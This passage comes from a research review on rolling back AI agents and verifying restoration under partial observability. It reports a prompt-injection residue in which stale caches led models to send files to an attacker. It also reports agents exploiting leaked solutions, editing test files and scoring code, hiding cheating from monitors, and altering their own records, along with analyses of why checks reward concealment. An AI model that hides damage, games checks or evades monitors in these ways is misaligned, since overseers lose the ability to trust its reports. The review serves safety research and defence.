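The old cache is also longer, which moves the final request to a later position and could itself explain the failures. To rule this out, Zhang and Yang replaced only the tokens for the attacker's address with the same number of neutral tokens. The length and every other token stayed the same, and all 25 failures disappeared.

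| Model | Size, in billions of parameters | Files sent to the attacker, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 | 9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 9 | 9 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 8 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8 | 0 |
| Phi-4 | 14 | 0 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 36 | 0 |

Model size doesn't explain why some models failed more often than others. In a separate run, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B failed all nine cases. The three models that never failed still had the deleted text in their caches, and nine safe results don't rule out an effect on a different request.

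A proper rollback function doesn't help if it leaves the cache unchanged. Zhang and Yang repeated the test on five of the families using LangGraph's own rollback, and confirmed each time that the attacker's address was gone from the restored checkpoint. The model still sent the file to the attacker in 25 of 45 cases. Telling the model in the prompt to distrust rejected content isn't enough either. When Zhang and Yang reran the original audit on the same five families with this instruction, failures fell only from 25 to 14 out of 45, probably because nothing in the cache marks which content the program rejected. Restoring the cache too does work, whether by rebuilding it, cutting it back to its earlier length or loading a saved copy.

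Some caches, such as the one in the serving program vLLM, avoid this problem by looking up stored computations by the text they came from and reusing them only if that text is in the current request. The risk arises when a program keeps one cache for a whole session and continues from it after text is deleted. Zhang and Yang couldn't determine how commercial providers' internal caches behave.

### What agents carry from one task to the next

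Developers usually test agents on one task at a time and wipe everything between tasks, but deployed agents often keep their conversation and files. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to 40 tasks in a row without wiping their memory. For the programming tasks, they reset the code repository to a specified version before each task, but the agent kept its conversation and home directory.

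In a pilot run by Froger and colleagues, a configuration error left the repository's hidden history readable. During the early tasks, the agents discovered that this history contained the reference solutions, and by the third task they were solving everything. The exploit never appeared when each task started from a clean session, because each reset erased the discovery. The researchers excluded this run from their results and report it only briefly, so it shows that such learning can happen but not how often. It also means that a test with resets can miss a fault that a deployed agent would find and keep using.

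Agents also carried over mistakes. On tasks in a simulated smartphone, one agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The script was reused in later tasks, along with its assumption that nobody has more than 130 contacts. Across 1,574 runs, scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for scripts that checked whether they had fetched everything. The difference may partly reflect differences between the tasks for which agents wrote each kind of script.

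The overall effect of keeping memory depended on the model. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well as they did from clean sessions, while DeepSeek v4 Pro's success rate fell by 5.9 percentage points on average. On the programming tasks, DeepSeek v4 Pro also edited existing test files 542 times, up from 56 with resets. All three models wrote and explored less, which saved effort when the retained memory was correct.

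### Keeping the lesson on purpose

Wiping an agent's memory at every rollback would prevent these problems, but it would also erase what the agent learned from the failed attempt. Zhuang and colleagues' AgentRewind did much worse without its short summary of what had gone wrong. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) specifies which information should survive.

Their system saves the environment and the agent's context before each action. From time to time, or when the agent asks, a reviewer (the same language model with a different prompt) judges whether the current attempt is worth continuing. If it isn't, the system looks for the latest checkpoint at which the obstacle did not yet exist and goes back to it. Before doing so, it updates a memory that no rollback touches. The memory has four parts:

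- the goal of the task
- facts about the environment and how it works
- what earlier attempts achieved
- why the latest attempt failed, and under what conditions

The memory deliberately omits the current state, which the agent must take from the restored checkpoint. Suppose an agent turns on a stove, heats some water and then rolls back. It can remember that the stove works, but it can't assume that the water is hot. Yu and colleagues treat any observation that depended on an undone action as needing a recheck.

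One test used DeepSeek-V3 on ScienceWorld, a benchmark of simulated science experiments, to compare the full system with versions that had only one of its two main parts.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent with no recovery | 67.9% |
| Rollback without the memory | 69.4% |
| Memory without rollback | 70.5% |
| Both | 76.8% |

Each part alone gained less than 3 percentage points, while the two together gained almost 9. The full system beat the best competing method by an average of 3.0 to 6.6 points across three benchmarks, depending on the model. It lost one of the nine comparisons, to a method that keeps written lessons but does not roll back.

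Training can also teach an agent to handle what it remembers. Froger and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on tasks that followed a long earlier session. The untrained model's success rate on the programming tasks was 20.2 points lower without resets than with them. Training on the same tasks from clean sessions left a 21.9-point gap, while training on several tasks in a row after the earlier session reduced it to 6.0 points. The model trained this way still reused earlier work, but it ran tests more than twice as often as the untrained one.

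Neither method separates lessons an agent should use from those it shouldn't. For example, "the hidden history contains the solutions" is a true and reusable fact about the environment, and using it raises the success rate. Yu and colleagues' agent memory is designed to store such facts, so an agent that found the exploit would probably remember it through every rollback unless someone added a rule against it.

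## How an agent can pass a restoration check while leaving damage

Most of the residues described so far were accidents. But if an agent loses reward for failing a restoration check, it has an incentive to prefer damage that the check misses over damage that it catches.

Suppose a robot has to move a heavy cabinet so that someone can paint the wall behind it, and then put it back. A supervisor compares photographs of the room from before and after. The robot can do the job in three ways:

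- It can lift the cabinet, which costs 5 in time and energy and leaves no damage.
- It can drag the cabinet, which costs 1 and scratches the open floor.
- It can drag the cabinet along a slower route, which costs 2 and scratches only the part of the floor that the cabinet covers at the end.

The table shows the robot's total penalty for each method. The last two columns assume that someone also moves the cabinet now and then to look underneath, finds any hidden damage with probability 0.1, and penalizes the robot for it.

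| Method | No check | Penalty of 10 for visible damage | Same penalty, plus audit with a fine of 20 | Same penalty, plus audit with a fine of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Drag, visible scratches | 1 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Drag, hidden scratches | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

With no check, the agent's easiest method is to drag the cabinet and leave visible scratches. The penalty makes it easiest to leave hidden scratches instead, and raising the penalty to 1,000 changes nothing because the hidden method never incurs it. The owner may be worse off than with no check, since people can repair a scratch they can see. Unlike an agent that offsets some of its earlier effects, this one undoes nothing and only changes where the damage is.

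If an audit finds hidden damage with probability p and the fine is F, the hidden method costs 2 + pF, so lifting, which costs 5, is cheapest when pF > 3. At p = 0.1 the fine must exceed 30, and at p = 0.01 it must exceed 300. Auditors may also blame the robot for old scratches, with probability f. Lifting then costs 5 + fF, and the condition becomes (p − f)F > 3. With p = 0.1 and f = 0.04, the fine must exceed 50. No fine is enough if f is at least as large as p, which is always the case when the auditor's tests cannot distinguish the damaged state from the restored one. If a trolley brought the cost of lifting below 2, lifting would be cheapest even without an audit.

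### Penalties during training

Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, analyses a similar choice for an agent that learns from reward. The agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a concealed way or report that the task is impossible. Cheating costs k and concealing it costs a further c. A monitor detects open cheating with probability d_O and concealed cheating with a lower probability d_K, and a detected cheat loses its reward of 1. Open cheating then pays 1 − d_O − k on average and concealed cheating pays 1 − d_K − c − k, so the penalty favours concealment whenever

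d_O − d_K > c.

For example, let k and c both be 0.05, d_O 0.9 and d_K 0.2. Open cheating then yields 0.05 and concealed cheating yields 0.70. If the effort of honest work reduces the reward by 0.2, honest work yields 0.80 on a task the agent is sure it can solve, so the penalty deters cheating there. On an impossible task, honest work yields nothing and concealed cheating is the best option. An agent that is unsure will choose concealed cheating if it thinks the task has more than a 12.5% chance of being impossible. This matters for restoration because many changes, such as metal wear, can't be undone. An agent rewarded only for a successful undo has the strongest reason to hide damage when it can't repair it.

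Hochberg considers two remedies besides better detection. One is to remove the reward for both detected and undetected cheating, for instance by repairing the flaw that made cheating possible. The other is to reward the agent for reporting that a task is impossible. This reward must exceed the reward for concealed cheating, and someone has to check some of the reports, or the agent may report solvable tasks as impossible. In simulations with a single neural network, concealed cheating often persisted to the end of training when the reward for reports began together with the penalty. Rewarding reports from the start prevented this in nearly all runs.

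The evidence from real models is mixed. Hochberg reanalysed 266 published training runs in which coding models were penalised when a *probe*, a classifier that reads a model's internal activations, gave a high score for deception. After training, 119 runs had low probe scores. In 75 of those, the code's pass rate was more than 10 percentage points higher on a visible test than on the full set of tests. Scoring the same code with a frozen copy of the original model exposed only 42 of the 75. A low score was therefore poor evidence of good behaviour. But gaps of more than 30 points became rarer with larger penalties, falling from 21 of 29 runs with no penalty to 13 of 90 with the largest. The data do not show that penalties made hidden failures more common.

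### Damage too unpredictable to count

Krakovna has pointed out that an agent could also exploit a gap in the side-effect penalty itself. Almost any action has later effects that nobody can foresee, so people usually hold one another responsible only for effects that are easy to predict. A penalty limited to predictable effects may give an agent a reason to cause unpredictable ones on purpose.

Suppose a penalty counts an item as damaged only if the damage is at least 50% likely under the agent's model. A plan with a 90% chance of breaking a particular lamp incurs the penalty, but a plan that is certain to break one of ten lamps avoids it if each lamp has only a 10% chance of being the one broken. Adding up the ten probabilities would fix this example, but applying the same rule to every detail of the world would again make all actions look harmful. Krakovna suggested limiting the agent's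 ability to model the effects of its actions, and acknowledged that this would make the agent less useful.

### Three routes to hidden damage

An inspector who finds scratches under the cabinet doesn't yet know why they are there. There are three possible explanations:

- *Nobody selected for them.* The cabinet's feet scratch the floor wherever it stands, and would do so if there were no camera. The cart's wear is damage of this kind.
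- *Training on the check favoured them.* The robot tried many routes in training, lost reward when scratches showed in the photograph, and kept the routes that scored well. It may have no idea that there is a camera.
- *The robot concealed them deliberately.* It predicted what the photograph would show and chose its route for that reason.

These explanations lead to different expectations about what further tests would find.

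| Evidence | Nobody selected for it | Training favoured it | Deliberate concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots trained without the check | About as much hidden damage | Less hidden damage | Depends on whether they expect a check |
| The supervisor moves the camera and tells the robot, with no further training | Scratches stay where they were | Scratches stay out of the old view, even if the new camera shows them | Scratches move out of the new view |
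| The robot's recorded reasoning | No mention of the camera | Need not mention the camera | May mention the camera |

None of these tests is conclusive. A robot trained with many camera positions might have learned a separate habit for each, which would look like planning. A mention of concealment in recorded reasoning is more informative than its absence. Hochberg describes an experiment in which a model lost reward whenever a second model caught it cheating. After prolonged training, it still cheated but no longer revealed its intent. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents in a July 2026 incident at OpenAI had altered small parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts examined.

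Before anyone can ask about causes, someone has to notice the hidden damage. Hochberg proposes comparing the monitor used in training with an independent one that plays no part in training or in choosing between models. Suppose that neither monitor flags honest work and that both catch open cheating equally often. The difference between the shares of runs they flag is then

(d′_K − d_K) · κ,

where d′_K is the independent monitor's chance of catching concealed cheating and κ is the share of runs that contain it. If the two monitors catch 60% and 10% of concealed cheating, and 20% of runs contain it, their flag rates will differ by 10 percentage points. A difference does not show that training on the check caused the concealment, because concealment can also arise without a monitor. Nor does agreement show that there is none, since whatever evades one monitor may evade the other.

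### Asking the agent what happened

An agent that leaves hidden damage may have information about it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how people could get that information. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and the system carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. A plan that keeps the diamond safe and a plan that tampers with the camera can lead to the same video.

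To predict the video correctly in the second case, though, the predictor must somehow account for the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder ones.

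This training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's information into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video. Asked whether the floor is scratched, both would say no for a clean floor and yes for a visible scratch. If the scratch is hidden under the cabinet, the translator would say yes and the simulator would say no. If the training data contain only the first two cases, both reporters answer perfectly, so training doesn't favour either. If the people who label the data sometimes make mistakes, training favours the simulator because it reproduces those mistakes.

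More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues recommend having many independent sensors. But they don't want to rely on this, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might get past all of them. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* responds to other suggestions:

- People could check the reporter's training answers against extra sensors that the predictor never had to predict. But the reporter might learn to predict those sensors as well, and simulate a better-informed person.
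- A second AI could design an experiment to reveal the tampering. But the experiment might itself tamper with something, and then its result would reveal little about what had happened before.
- People could look for plans that resemble obvious tampering. But a small change to a plan for covert tampering might lead to no tampering at all, which would leave nothing obvious to compare it with.

The response claims only that these failures are possible, and gives no estimate of how likely they are.

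Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state two theorems about this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an agent *robustly capable* if it performs as well as possible under every change to its environment. The first theorem is that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will simulate the evaluator. The second is about an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. Training may still produce an agent that simulates this evaluator if the training method doesn't favor some agents that are robustly capable in training over others.

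The second theorem is worded with "may", so it rules out a guarantee of honesty but doesn't make dishonesty likely. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine an agent's internal computations, which provide evidence that the outward behaviour of two agents, or the appearance of two floors, does not. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduces 12 datasets for testing whether activations track the truth when a model's answers are unreliable. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* aims to distinguish cases where a model predicts that the diamond will stay from cases where it predicts that the diamond will only appear to stay.

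*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a model under oversight of varying quality and telling it how good the oversight is. In use, the model is supposed to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. It must still generalise correctly beyond the best oversight it had in training.

### Detecting tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced datasets for studying the diamond problem experimentally. Each example has several yes-or-no measurements of whether some outcome occurred. When all the measurements are positive, the example is a *real positive* if the outcome occurred and a *fake positive* if it did not. The detector trains on a trusted set of easy examples, where the measurements are always right, and an untrusted set, where some may be wrong and the true answers are never provided.

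In one dataset, short programs move objects in and out of a simulated vault, and the measurements are the shine, hardness and name of what is inside. After the diamond is gone, a hard rock can still give the right hardness reading. The other datasets use edited texts, stories about an AI with a profit target, and programs that may pass their tests without being correct.

Each detector scores every example and is evaluated by the probability that a random real positive scores higher than a random fake one. Guessing would give 0.5. Partly successful tampering can make measurements disagree, so one of the more successful methods trains a probe on the model's activations to recognise examples where they do. It then applies the probe to cases where all the measurements agree.

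This method did best on the stories and the edited texts but was far from perfect. On the vault programs, four methods beat the simple baselines, although the paper contradicts itself about whether they came close to the best achievable result. None did much better than the baselines at recognising incorrect programs.

Roger and colleagues built the fake positives into the data, so no model learned to tamper to earn a reward. They note that two of the datasets, the edited texts and the programs with tests, contain no strong evidence left over from failed tampering. An agent whose hidden damage never produces conflicting measurements would probably be harder to catch.

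### Raters who see only part of the result

Often people judge whether the result looks good instead of using a fixed check. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model to produce results that people prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what this training rewards when people see only part of the state. In the paper's model, a rater forms a belief about what happened and judges the average value of the possibilities. Standard RLHF then favours the policy whose results look best on average, even if another policy is better.

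Suppose an assistant installs software, and half its attempts succeed. A success is worth 10, and never trying is worth 0. A failure with a visible error message is worth −5, and one with a hidden message is worth −8 because nobody fixes it. A rater who sees no message thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant never tried, so the rater values a hidden failure at −0.8.

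| Policy | True average value | How it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Show errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Hide errors | 1.0 | 4.6 |

Training on this rater's judgments would favour hiding errors. The incentive disappears if the rater thinks a missing message is more than 62.5% likely to mean a hidden failure.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. A policy inflates relative to a reference policy if the rater overestimates it by more on average and it also looks better to the rater. *Overjustification* is the opposite problem, in which an agent reduces the rater's underestimation of its work but does worse overall. A robot that lifts the cabinet and then spends an hour photographing the undamaged floor may be overjustifying. These are, in one sense, the only ways the training can go wrong. Lang and colleagues prove that if each state always gives the same observation, a policy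 that looks best but isn't must show at least one of the two problems relative to a policy that is best but doesn't look it.

A natural remedy is to account for what the rater could see. In four small experiments, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while a version with an exact model of the rater's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, because the feedback did not fully determine what the rater wanted. In the remaining experiment, the assistant still hid errors. If people never see whether an error was hidden, their judgments may not reveal how much they would mind. The remedy also requires knowing what raters believe, which is hard outside a small example.

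### When an honest assistant hides information

An agent that reduces what people can see isn't necessarily concealing damage. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, consider an assistant with exactly the same goal as the person it helps. They define an action as *interfering with observations* if another action would have the same effects and rewards but give the person more information. They prove that in some situations, every best combination of human and assistant behaviour includes such actions.

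In one example, a person is choosing among up to ten versions of a program, some of which won't work with the other software on the computer. The assistant knows which versions are compatible but can't tell the person. It can only remove versions from the list, so the best it can do is remove the incompatible ones so that the person chooses one that works.

Three further results limit this conclusion. The assistant never needs to interfere if it has no information that the person lacks. It also doesn't need to interfere if it can send messages freely, because it could show the complete list and say which versions work. Emmons and colleagues note that, in practice, messages take time and people may misunderstand them. Finally, if the person knows the assistant's policy, they learn more from the shortened list than from the full one, because every remaining version must be compatible. Emmons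 and colleagues prove that there is always a best policy that avoids interference when the policy is judged as a whole, by what a person who knows it can learn.

Because people make mistakes, they can also do better with less information. Suppose someone must choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual gives the right setting's exact value, while a short summary identifies only which setting is better, so the reader knows only that the right setting is worth 4 on average. In a standard model of human error, people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value. With the error parameter set to 1, the average result is about 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

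In a restoration check, a missing log entry or a shortened report is a reason to look further but not proof of concealment. The case that the agent interfered is weakest when the agent has an easy way to say what it left out and why.

### How often agents change the scorer

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured how often agents tamper with a check they can edit. The agents had to improve machine-learning programs for credit risk, image recognition and text sentiment. In an open workspace, an agent could also change the code that calculated its score, while in a locked one, the score came from a copy of that code that the agent couldn't change. The prompt asked the agents to improve the score and did not mention tampering.

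The agents tried to change the scoring code in about half of their runs. Every attempt succeeded in open workspaces, and none did in locked ones. In ordinary agent runs, locking the scorer increased the median running time by about 25 to 31%. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, full protection added about 2%, and the detectors never raised a false alarm.

Atinafu and Cohen also ran scripted attacks that each changed the scorer and trained on the test data. Locking the scorer stopped only the scorer changes, and blocking access to the test data stopped only the training on it. Using the two protections together stopped both actions.

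The experiment used two small, older language models, TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5, so its rates may not apply to current agents. Both models had the same rate of attempts, and the runs were split evenly between two kinds of agent, so one kind may have edited the scorer every time and the other never. Any edit to the scoring script counted as an attempt, whatever the reason, so the results do not show whether the agents intended to cheat. They do show that a protected copy keeps such edits from affecting the score.

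## Building a restoration criterion under partial observability

A workable restoration criterion has to specify which differences count and for whom, which tests the checker may run, how long the result has to hold, which baseline to compare against, and how sure the checker must be.

The US rules for closing nuclear facilities, *Radiological Criteria for License Termination* (eCFR, 1997), settle most of these points. A site can be approved for unrestricted use without being restored exactly to its original state. The radiation it adds to the background must give an average member of the most exposed group no more than 25 millirem a year, and the owner must have reduced that radiation as far as is reasonable. What is reasonable depends partly on the harm the clean-up may cause, such as deaths in traffic accidents while waste is trucked away.

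| What to fix | Nuclear site | Cart |
|---|---|---|
| Differences that count | Yearly radiation dose | Crossings left |
| For whom | Average member of the most exposed group | The next driver |
| Tests allowed | Radiation measurements | Reading the room and the log |
| Horizon | The worst year of the next 1,000 | Two crossings |
| Baseline | Background radiation | The cart as it left the workshop |
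| Confidence | Left to the statistics of the site survey | 95% |

The rules also let the regulator reopen a case and demand more cleaning only if new information shows that the site never met the criterion and that the remaining radiation could be a significant threat.

Nobody can measure what the site's background would be if the facility had never existed, so surveyors use a similar place nearby. EPA's *MARSSIM Revision 2 Volume 2 Appendices* (2026), part of a US government manual for surveying such sites, includes an example that compares interior concrete with concrete from a reference area. Surveyors set the confidence level by choosing alpha, the highest acceptable chance of rejecting the starting hypothesis when it is true. EPA's *MARSSIM Glossary* (2000) explains alpha as the amount of evidence a decision maker wants before giving up that hypothesis.

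The starting hypothesis therefore determines which error weak evidence makes more likely. Guidance from EPA (2015) on releasing equipment covers two scenarios. In Scenario A, equipment counts as contaminated until the measurements show otherwise, so weak evidence makes clean equipment more likely to fail. In Scenario B, it counts as clean until the measurements show otherwise, so weak evidence makes contaminated equipment more likely to pass. An agent that wants to pass has a reason to keep the evidence weak only under Scenario B.

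### A criterion based on belief

One way to combine these choices is to accept a system as restored only if

Pr(s ~ s₀ | h) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here s is the present state and s₀ is the baseline. The relation s ~ s₀ means that the two states do not differ in any way that matters within the horizon, a standard that can range from k-step equivalence to identity. The history h also includes test results and whatever the checker knew at the start. The tolerance δ is the highest acceptable probability of a difference that matters.

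The inspector in the earlier example thinks the cart is equally likely to be in (A,0) or (A,2). If the next driver needs only one crossing, either state will do, so the probability that the cart is in a suitable state is 1. If the driver needs two, only (A,0) will do, and the probability is 1/2. The inspector should accept the cart in the first case and reject it in the second, even though the belief is the same in both.

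The baseline may also be uncertain. If a switch was at 0 with probability 0.9 before an agent set it to 1, setting it back to 0 has a 10% chance of restoring the wrong state, which meets the criterion at a tolerance of 10% but not at 5%.

Costs can guide the choice of δ. Suppose replacing a system costs 300 and accepting a damaged one costs 10,000. Accepting is cheaper on average if the probability of damage is below 3%. But small risks add up over many decisions. If an agent relies on 100 restorations, each with an independent 1% chance of hidden damage, the chance that all of them are genuine is about 37%.

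### What a passed test is worth

Suppose 100 out of every 1,000 systems have hidden damage after an undo. If the reading matches the old one in all 1,000 cases, the match leaves the probability of damage at 10%. A further test detects 80% of damaged systems and never flags a sound one. All 900 sound systems pass it, along with 20 damaged ones, so the probability of damage after a pass is 20/920, or about 2.2%. If a second test independently detects 80% of damaged systems, also without false alarms, only 4 of those 20 pass, and the probability falls to 4/904, or about 0.4%.

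"Independently" means that the second test catches 80% of the damage *that the first one missed*. If it catches only half of that damage, the probability of damage after passing both tests is 1.1%. If both tests miss the same damage, the probability stays at 2.2%.

Bayes' rule gives the general form:

odds of damage after a pass = odds before × Pr(pass | damaged) / Pr(pass | sound).

A few false alarms barely change the probability of damage after a pass. If the first test wrongly flags 5% of sound systems, that probability is 2.3%. But a failed test then no longer proves damage, because the probability of damage after a failure is only 64%.

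Tests that an agent can foresee are not independent, because the agent can choose damage that passes all of them. Suppose an agent chose the damage in 50 of the 100 damaged systems this way, and the damage in the other 50 is accidental. After two tests, all 50 systems with chosen damage and 2 with accidental damage remain, so 52 of the remaining 952 systems are damaged, or 5.5%. More tests of the same kind cannot reduce this share below 50 in 950, or 5.3%.

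One remedy is to choose the test at random after the agent has finished. Suppose there are five possible tests, and all but one of them detect any given kind of damage. Even an agent that knows all five can't predict which will be used, so one random test catches its damage 80% of the time, and two different tests always catch it. Random audits deter hidden damage for the same reason. Random selection doesn't help with damage that all five tests miss.

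The checker also needs to see failed attempts. If the first test misses damage at random each time, and an agent may take it up to three times and report only a pass, about 49 of the 100 damaged systems will be reported as passing. The probability of damage after a reported pass is then about 5%. A single failure in the full history would have shown that the system was damaged, because this test never raises false alarms.

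The starting figure of 10% should ideally come from similar systems that someone later took apart. A checker who is unsure of it can require the system to meet the 3% tolerance under every plausible figure. If the true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 30%, one pass leaves a probability between 1.0% and 7.9%, so the upper figure is still too high. A second independent pass lowers it to 1.7%. A checker who starts at 2% would accept the system without testing it. A low starting probability therefore has the same effect as Scenario B and needs its own evidence.

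### Ways to get better evidence

| Method | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| More sensors | Equipment and data | Variables nobody thought to measure |
| Tests under load | Downtime and wear | Faults that appear later or under heavier loads |
| Judging the record of actions | Logging and review | Unlogged changes and unknown effects |
| Recording before acting | Time and storage, even if nothing goes wrong | Whatever the record leaves out |
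| Rebuilding from a known source | New parts or copies, and loss of later work | Flaws in the source and effects elsewhere |

An extra sensor can make a large difference if it measures the relevant hidden variable. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax overheated. With only an ordinary camera, the robot failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With a thermal camera as well, it lifted the pan every time.

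The ordinary camera's images were a weak guide to whether the wax was overheating. A simple classifier using them was only 63% accurate when safe and overheated moments counted equally, and guessing would give 50%. This weakness was easy to overlook because the classifier's accuracy without that weighting was 87%.

The thermal camera also helped when the robot had it only during training. Using a model that had learned to predict thermal images from ordinary ones, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials. It lifted the pan earlier than the robot with both cameras, and at more varied temperatures, because it still had no thermal camera during the trials.

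In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Kim and colleagues set the robot's caution so that spills would be rare. With a full bottle, it spilled in 14% of trials whether or not it had a touch sensor. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, it went ahead in 60% of trials with the touch sensor but only 18% without it. Similarly, a restoration check that lacks the right sensor can pass fewer damaged systems only by rejecting more sound ones.

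Tests under load can separate states that look the same at rest, but they may also cause damage. Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are damaged, and the test that catches 80% of damage also harms 1% of the sound systems it passes. Then 920 systems pass, and 29 of those are now damaged, including 20 that the test missed and 9 that it harmed. The share of passing systems that are damaged is therefore 3.2%, compared with 2.2% if the test were harmless. Repeating the test lowers this share at first, but never below about 1.25%, because each round adds new damage. A checker that tolerates at most a 1% chance of damage would need a gentler test.

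The record of actions can be more informative than either. Suppose that in 1,000 jobs the cabinet-moving robot dragged the cabinet 200 times, leaving scratches underneath in half of those jobs and in none of the others. The photographs are the same in all 1,000 cases, so with photographs alone, the probability of hidden scratches is 10% for every job. A log of how the robot moved the cabinet raises this to 50% for the dragged cabinets and lowers it to zero for the rest, so the checker can inspect only 200 floors. Even if a dragged job passes the 80% test, the probability of scratches is still 17%, so someone should probably move the cabinet and look. The log has to be kept where the robot can't change it, since agents sometimes alter their own records.

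None of this shows whether a scratch was there before the robot came. A photograph of the floor under the cabinet, taken as soon as the robot lifts it, would show this and prevent the robot from being blamed for old damage. Recording the earlier state is most useful when the action will overwrite it, as with the switch. But someone has to decide what to record before knowing what will go wrong.

Rebuilding makes much of the history irrelevant. If a mechanic fits new wheels, the checker no longer needs to know how often the old ones crossed, but does need to know how reliable the source of the new ones is. If one new set in 200 is faulty, the probability of a wheel fault is 0.5% before any test. A repair removes only the damage that someone has found. Rebuilding also works for some software, such as a language model's cache. But it can erase work that others have added since, and a person's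 beliefs have no clean copy to rebuild from.

### Filters and shields that act on beliefs

Robotics researchers face a similar problem when they build *safety filters* and *shields*, programs that check each action an agent proposes and block or replace dangerous ones. A restoration criterion tests whether the present state matches an earlier one, while a shield tests whether the next action is safe in the present state. Both tests have to work without direct access to the state.

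The strictest approach allows an action only if it is safe in every state that is still possible given the history. The shield in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) works this way and ignores how likely each state is. The number of sets of possible states grows exponentially with the number of aliased observations, so Carr and colleagues split the problem into smaller ones. This cut the computing time for a maze on a 10-by-10 grid from 598 seconds to 55. On a 20-by-20 grid, the undivided method ran out of time, while the divided one took 1,605 seconds.

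Such a shield corresponds to a tolerance of zero. In the calculation above, no system could pass at that tolerance, because a test that misses some damage never brings the probability of damage to zero.

*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses probabilities instead. Its shield allows an action only if the action is acceptable with probability at least β under *every* belief consistent with the history. Many beliefs can fit the same history because the shield has only ranges for the sensor's error rates, estimated from a limited number of labelled examples.

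They give an example with two states, where the action is safe only in state 1. The belief in state 1 starts between 0.4 and 0.6. The sensor then gives a reading that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. In the worst case, the new belief in state 1 is

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

and in the best case it is about 0.87. With β = 0.6, the shield blocks the action. A shield that used the middle of each range would calculate 0.73 and allow it. A restoration checker with uncertain error rates could use the same worst-case rule.

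Scarbro and Mangal tested this shield in simulations, two of which show the trade-off well. In one, an aircraft taxis along a runway with an unreliable vision system. The other is a grid with obstacles, where 50 states produce only three different observations. A run could fail, get stuck because the shield blocked every action, or finish safely. The table gives the results for each shield at the threshold that produced the fewest failures.

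| What the shield uses | Aircraft: failed | Aircraft: stuck | Grid: failed | Grid: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1–2% | 98–99% |
| One belief from the history | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52% |
| Every consistent belief | 25.5% | 21.5% | 6% | 80% |

The memoryless shield avoided failures only by stopping almost every run. Considering every consistent belief reduced failures compared with using one. It also raised the share of aircraft runs that finished safely from 49% to 53%, but lowered that share on the grid from 32% to 14%. An older shield with zero tolerance blocked almost all aircraft runs from the first step. The new shield was too slow for the two largest problems. On one of these, a refuelling problem, the memoryless shield did best, with about 97% of runs finishing safely.

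When a filter treats similar-looking states alike, its errors depend on how it groups them. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, study filters that read a *latent*, a short list of numbers into which a neural network compresses camera images and other readings. They divide the possible latents and actions into cells. A filter that gives one verdict per cell can refuse an unsafe action only by refusing every safe action in the same cell. They call the share of safe actions that fall in cells with unsafe ones the *overlap*. This is the smallest share of safe actions the filter can refuse while accepting no unsafe ones in the data. If a checker sees only which room a cart is in, all carts in A fall in the same cell, so a single worn cart there makes the overlap 100% for carts in A.

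In one experiment, a ball moved through a simulated maze with a randomly placed block that was visible only through the camera. The experiment compared three latents, each with a filter calibrated to accept about 2% of all unsafe actions. These filters could also distinguish between cases within the same cell.

| How the network learned the latent | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted, block only | Goals reached |
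|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting what happens next | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Predicting what happens next, and safety | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Predicting safety only | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

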